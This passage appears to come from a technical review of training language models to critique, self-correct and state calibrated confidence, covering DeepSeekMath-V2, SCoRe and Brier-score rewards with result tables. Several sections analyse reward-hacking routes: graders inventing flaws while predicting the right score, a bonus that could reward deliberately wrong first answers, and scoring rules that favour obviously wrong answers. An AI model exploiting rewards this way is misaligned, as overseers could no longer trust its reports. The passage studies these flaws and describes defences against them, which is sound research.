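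One version of the model learned only from the verdict at the end of each critique and not from the reasoning before it, which is close to an ablation of the reasoning. When this version used its own verdicts to choose among eight continuations of unsafe prompts, it chose a safe one 70.0% of the time, compared with 73.5% after training on the whole critique. The gap is small for a single test, so it is only weak evidence that learning the reasoning helped. Training on the verdicts mattered more. A model without training on the verdicts chose a safe continuation only 47.5% of the time, although 52.0% of its continuations were safe.

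For mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model first learned to imitate a teacher's critiques. In a final stage, it earned a reward when its verdict matched that of an automatic answer checker. The table shows its accuracy after that stage with four ways of choosing an answer. In the last column, each answer's vote is weighted by the share of the model's eight critiques of it that were favourable.

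| Test | Single answer | Best by self-judgment | Majority of eight | Weighted majority of eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500 | 52.3% | 60.9% | 63.1% | 65.3% |
| GSM8K | 82.9% | 87.2% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| AMC23 | 24.4% | 30.8% | 28.2% | 30.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.2% | 29.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 34.0% | 36.0% | 39.1% | 40.1% |

The model could tell its better answers from its worse ones, but on four of the five tests a majority vote was more accurate than its self-judgment. Combining the two worked best, beating the vote alone by 0.7 to 2.6 points, but it takes more computation. On MATH500, a typical critique has 84 tokens and a typical solution 815, so eight critiques take almost as many tokens as another solution. A fairer comparison would be with a majority vote among 14 or 15 answers.

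Imitation was not enough for this task either. After the first stage, choosing by self-judgment was worse than choosing at random on two of the five tests. Weighting the vote helped on only two tests before the final stage, but on all five after it.

The model also solved more problems than one trained with reinforcement learning but without post-thinking. But it had gone through more stages of training, and Tan and colleagues say the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning to judge.

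The self-judge caught errors more reliably on some tests than on others. On OlympiadBench, the hardest mathematics test, it caught 80.6% of wrong solutions. On GSM8K, where the problems are easy, it accepted 95.5% of correct solutions but caught only 45.3% of wrong ones. Its overall accuracy was still highest on GSM8K because most solutions there were correct.

Tan and colleagues' examples suggest that a critique is more useful when it checks the answer by a different method instead of repeating the calculation. In one example, the model substituted its solution back into the original equation and saw that it didn't fit. In another, it recalculated a polynomial remainder, repeated its mistake and approved the answer. Training had not removed the tendency to repeat errors, which also limits self-correction in untrained models.

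### Invented flaws

Developers who reward critiques directly need someone to judge which critiques are good. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI took this approach to train models, called critics, to find bugs in code. According to Ankner and colleagues, the training used reinforcement learning based on people's preferences between critiques. The critics helped people find bugs but also invented some, which could mislead a person who trusted them. People working with a critic reported fewer invented bugs than the critic did alone.

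People who prefer thorough-looking critiques may reward false or trivial complaints, especially when the complaints take effort to check. Rewarding only the verdict doesn't solve this, as the bookstore example shows. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to grade mathematical proofs. Experts had scored each proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors and 0 if it had fatal ones. The grader listed the problems it found and predicted the score, and its reward was 1 − |predicted score − expert score|. It could therefore earn the full reward on a flawed proof by predicting the right score, even if the problems it listed didn't exist.

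The researchers therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on critiques graded by experts to check whether the listed problems were real and justified the score. The researchers then multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a right score with invented flaws earned little or nothing. The average rating of the grader's critiques on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader's scores stayed as accurate as before.

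The critiques improved substantially even though the scores became no more accurate, which shows that the accuracy of a grader's verdicts reveals little about the quality of its critiques. The improvement is probably overstated, though, because the grader had been trained to get high ratings from the same meta-verifier that rated the critiques.

The method works because checking a claimed flaw is easier than finding one. Shao and colleagues used it to label new proofs without experts. The grader wrote many critiques of each proof, and the meta-verifier checked every reported flaw several times. A proof got the lowest score that any critique gave it, provided enough of the critiques giving that score held up. If no critique found a valid flaw, the proof counted as correct. This process entirely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and the researchers report that its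 labels agreed well with experts in quality checks.

For open-ended responses, researchers have started to compare a critique's claims with those people made. *EnGRICH* (2026) tests trained judges in this way. GPT-5.5 turns human feedback on a pair of responses into a checklist of three to seven points and matches the judge's claims against it. With *M* matches, *a* claims by the judge and *h* points on the checklist,

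F1 = 2*M* / (*a* + *h*)

A judge that makes eight claims and matches three of the four points people raised scores 6/12 = 0.50. Dropping four unmatched claims raises the score to 6/8 = 0.75, so padding a critique with trivial complaints lowers it. But the judge also loses points for reporting a real flaw that no person mentioned. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses a similar measure and a second that avoids this problem by having a model check the critique against the responses themselves. In *ReflectRM* (2026), a judge compares two critiques of the same pair of responses and decides which is more accurate, fair and insightful. Both checks depend on a model that could accept an invented flaw.

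### Training for self-correction

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind found that training Gemini 1.5 Flash on many examples of good corrections did little to teach it self-correction. They had the model answer mathematics problems twice. Before the second attempt, they told it that its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct any error.

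In one kind of imitation, the model learned from its own successful corrections, and in the other from artificial ones that paired a wrong solution with a right one to the same problem. Kumar and colleagues then developed SCoRe, a method that uses reinforcement learning. The table gives the shares of right answers broken (*b*) and wrong answers fixed (*f*), calculated from their figures.

| Training | First attempt | *b* | *f* | Second attempt |
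| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.6% | 30.0% | 9.7% | 41.4% |
| Imitating successful corrections | 55.4% | 35.4% | 12.1% | 41.2% |
| The same, plus right answers left right | 53.6% | 4.1% | 5.6% | 54.0% |
| Imitating artificial corrections | 52.4% | 6.9% | 11.3% | 54.2% |
| The same, plus right answers left right | 55.0% | 0% | 0% | 55.0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 2.3% | 14.5% | 64.4% |

A model trained only on successful corrections learned to change its answers but not when to keep them. When examples in which both attempts were right were added to the training data, the model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones, but it also corrected fewer wrong answers. When the corrections were artificial, adding these examples stopped the model from changing any right answers to wrong ones or wrong answers to right ones.

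Kumar and colleagues identify two reasons. The first is that the model learned to correct a fixed set of solutions from before its training. As training continued, it got better at correcting those and worse at correcting the solutions it now wrote itself. The same happened with code. A model trained on artificial corrections repaired another model's programs almost as well as one trained with SCoRe (59.8% against 60.6%), but when it revised its own programs, its success rate fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

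The second reason is that a model can do well in training without learning to correct anything. It can give its best answer first and then repeat it with little or no editing. Ordinary reinforcement learning on two attempts also had this result, improving both attempts but not the difference between them.

SCoRe addresses this in two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward only for its second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those it gave before this training, so it has to learn to improve on them. In the second stage, each answer earns a reward (*r*₁ and *r*₂) of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second answer also earns a bonus of α(*r*₂ − *r*₁), which is positive if the model corrects a wrong answer and negative if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

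The bonus could teach the model to get its first answer wrong on purpose and then fix it. The total reward is *r*₁ + *r*₂ + α(*r*₂ − *r*₁), or (1 − α)*r*₁ + (1 + α)*r*₂. When α is above 1, as Kumar and colleagues recommend, a wrong first answer followed by a correct one earns the highest reward. The model doesn't seem to have learned to do this, since its first-attempt accuracy rose to 60.0%.

The researchers describe SCoRe as improving self-correction by 15.6 points, because the change in accuracy between attempts went from −11.2 to +4.4 points. Much of that improvement comes from the model no longer changing right answers to wrong ones. A stricter comparison is with a model they trained by reinforcement learning to answer only once. That model got 61.8% right, so learning to correct added 2.6 points to the best single-answer result. On code, the gain between attempts was larger, from 52.4%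 to 64.6%.

Self-correction also raised accuracy more than majority voting alone when both used the same amount of computation. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote among independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Writing 16 solutions, correcting each once and then voting raised it by 10.5 points.

SCoRe's second attempt is a new solution and not a critique, so these results show that training can improve revision but not that writing down the flaws helps. *DeepSeekMath-V2* comes closer to self-critique. Shao and colleagues found that when their model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same reply, it tended to declare the proof correct even if the separate grader easily found flaws. They then trained it with a reward of 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times the quality of the self-assessment. These are the rewards in four cases:

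| Proof | Self-assessment | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Says it is correct | 1.00 |
| Fatally flawed | Names the real flaws | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Says it is correct | 0 |
| Fatally flawed | Gives the right score but invents the flaws | 0 |

A model that can't find a proof gets a higher reward for reporting the real flaws in its attempt than for leaving them out, and the highest reward for fixing them before it answers.

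After this training, the model's proofs of problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad improved as it revised them up to seven times using its own assessments. The proofs it rated highest were also clearly better than its average ones. DeepSeek's own grader scored the proofs in both tests, so any errors the grader misses could have affected both results.

The competition results don't have this weakness, because human experts checked the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. This took a lot of computation, starting with 64 proofs per problem and 64 critiques of each proof. When the model failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify the real gaps in its proofs. Shao and colleagues did not report how the system would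 do if the grader gave only scores, so it is unclear how much the written critiques contributed.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning for reasoning models usually gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and admitting doubt earns nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models state a confidence *c* after their reasoning and subtracted the Brier score from the usual reward:

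reward = *y* − (*c* − *y*)²

Here *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is *p*² − (*c* − *p*)². The second term is zero only when *c* = *p*, so the model earns the most by reporting a confidence equal to its actual chance of being right. The expected reward is then *p*², which grows with *p*, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

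For example, a model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36 if it reports 60% confidence, but only 0.27 if it reports 30% and 0.20 if it reports 100%. Deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

Some other rules that reward honesty lack this second property. The logarithmic rule penalises a right answer by −ln *c* and a wrong one by −ln(1 − *c*), and the penalty has no upper limit. A model with a 60% chance of being right would then expect a score of 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073 even if it reported its confidence honestly. It could score 0 by giving an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the Brier score prevents this because it can't exceed 1. But the penalty's weight also matters. If the Brier penalty counted double, an honest model with a 40% chance of being right would expect 0.4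 − 2 × 0.24 = −0.08, and the obviously wrong answer would again score higher.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the necessary paragraphs. They then tested it on new questions of this kind and on six other datasets.

| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other datasets: calibration error | Other datasets: AUROC |
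| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Usual reward, with a separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After training with the usual reward, the model's confidence was useless. It answered 37% of the HotpotQA questions incorrectly, and its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37, as they would be if it claimed 100% confidence every time. Adding the Brier term to the reward corrected this with almost no loss of accuracy.

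Much of the correction came from lowering confidence in general. A model that always reported 62% confidence on HotpotQA would have had perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.235, compared with the trained model's 0.21. The trained model could still partly tell which answers were wrong, with an AUROC of 0.69.

The separate classifier comes closest to a version that doesn't reason about confidence, since it read the model's solution and output a probability directly. It was nearly as good as the trained model on HotpotQA, but the trained model ranked its answers much better on the other datasets. Damani and colleagues suggest that reasoning about uncertainty helped, but they also offer two other explanations. The model's confidence had to keep adjusting as its answers improved during training, and a single model could use what it had learned about solving the questions to judge its answers.

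Tan and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on competition mathematics, using a Brier reward for critiques written after the answer. Averaged over five tests, its AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.61 for a model trained only to give right answers and asked for its confidence in a second prompt. Calibration error was 0.107, compared with 0.195. When the critique-trained model declined to answer if its confidence was below 50%, it got 82.8% of its remaining answers right, compared with 78.6% for the other model.

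The confidence training used one right and one wrong solution for each problem. A model calibrated to that data would learn probabilities suited to a set in which half the answers are right, whereas 79% of the test answers were right. Balancing the examples keeps the model from always giving the same verdict, but it may also have made its confidence too low on easy questions.

### Tasks without checkable answers

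Self-judgment learned on mathematics doesn't reliably carry over to other subjects. Tan and colleagues' Llama model, trained to label its solutions as correct or incorrect, correctly judged only 51.8% of its answers to GPQA-Diamond's science questions, close to chance. It tended to guess which option was correct and reject any solution with a different answer. The Qwen model trained with the Brier reward did better on the same questions, with an AUROC of 0.76, up from 0.60 without confidence training. The two experiments used different models as well as different rewards, so the reward may not explain the difference.

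Training on preferences covers a wider range of tasks, and Ankner and colleagues' gains on chat and safety show that written critiques can help where there is no answer to calculate. But when their reward models chose among 16 responses to open-ended requests, critiques raised the win rate by only 1.84 percentage points for the small model and 0.89 for the large one. Llama 3.1 405B both labelled the training data and judged which responses won, so the gains partly reflect agreement with that model.

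Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning outperformed imitation by the most in domains where more of the questions required reasoning. The line they fitted to this trend predicts no gain where no questions require reasoning, though it is based on only five domains. The trend resembles the pattern for untrained judges, for which reasoning helped most in mathematics and code.

Proofs have no final number to compare with an answer key, but experts can agree on whether a step follows. Labels for research proposals are less certain. Other experts would probably dispute about a quarter of the preferences in TASTE. Training a judge on these labels would also reward it for matching the disputed preferences, and it would learn to write critiques that defend them.
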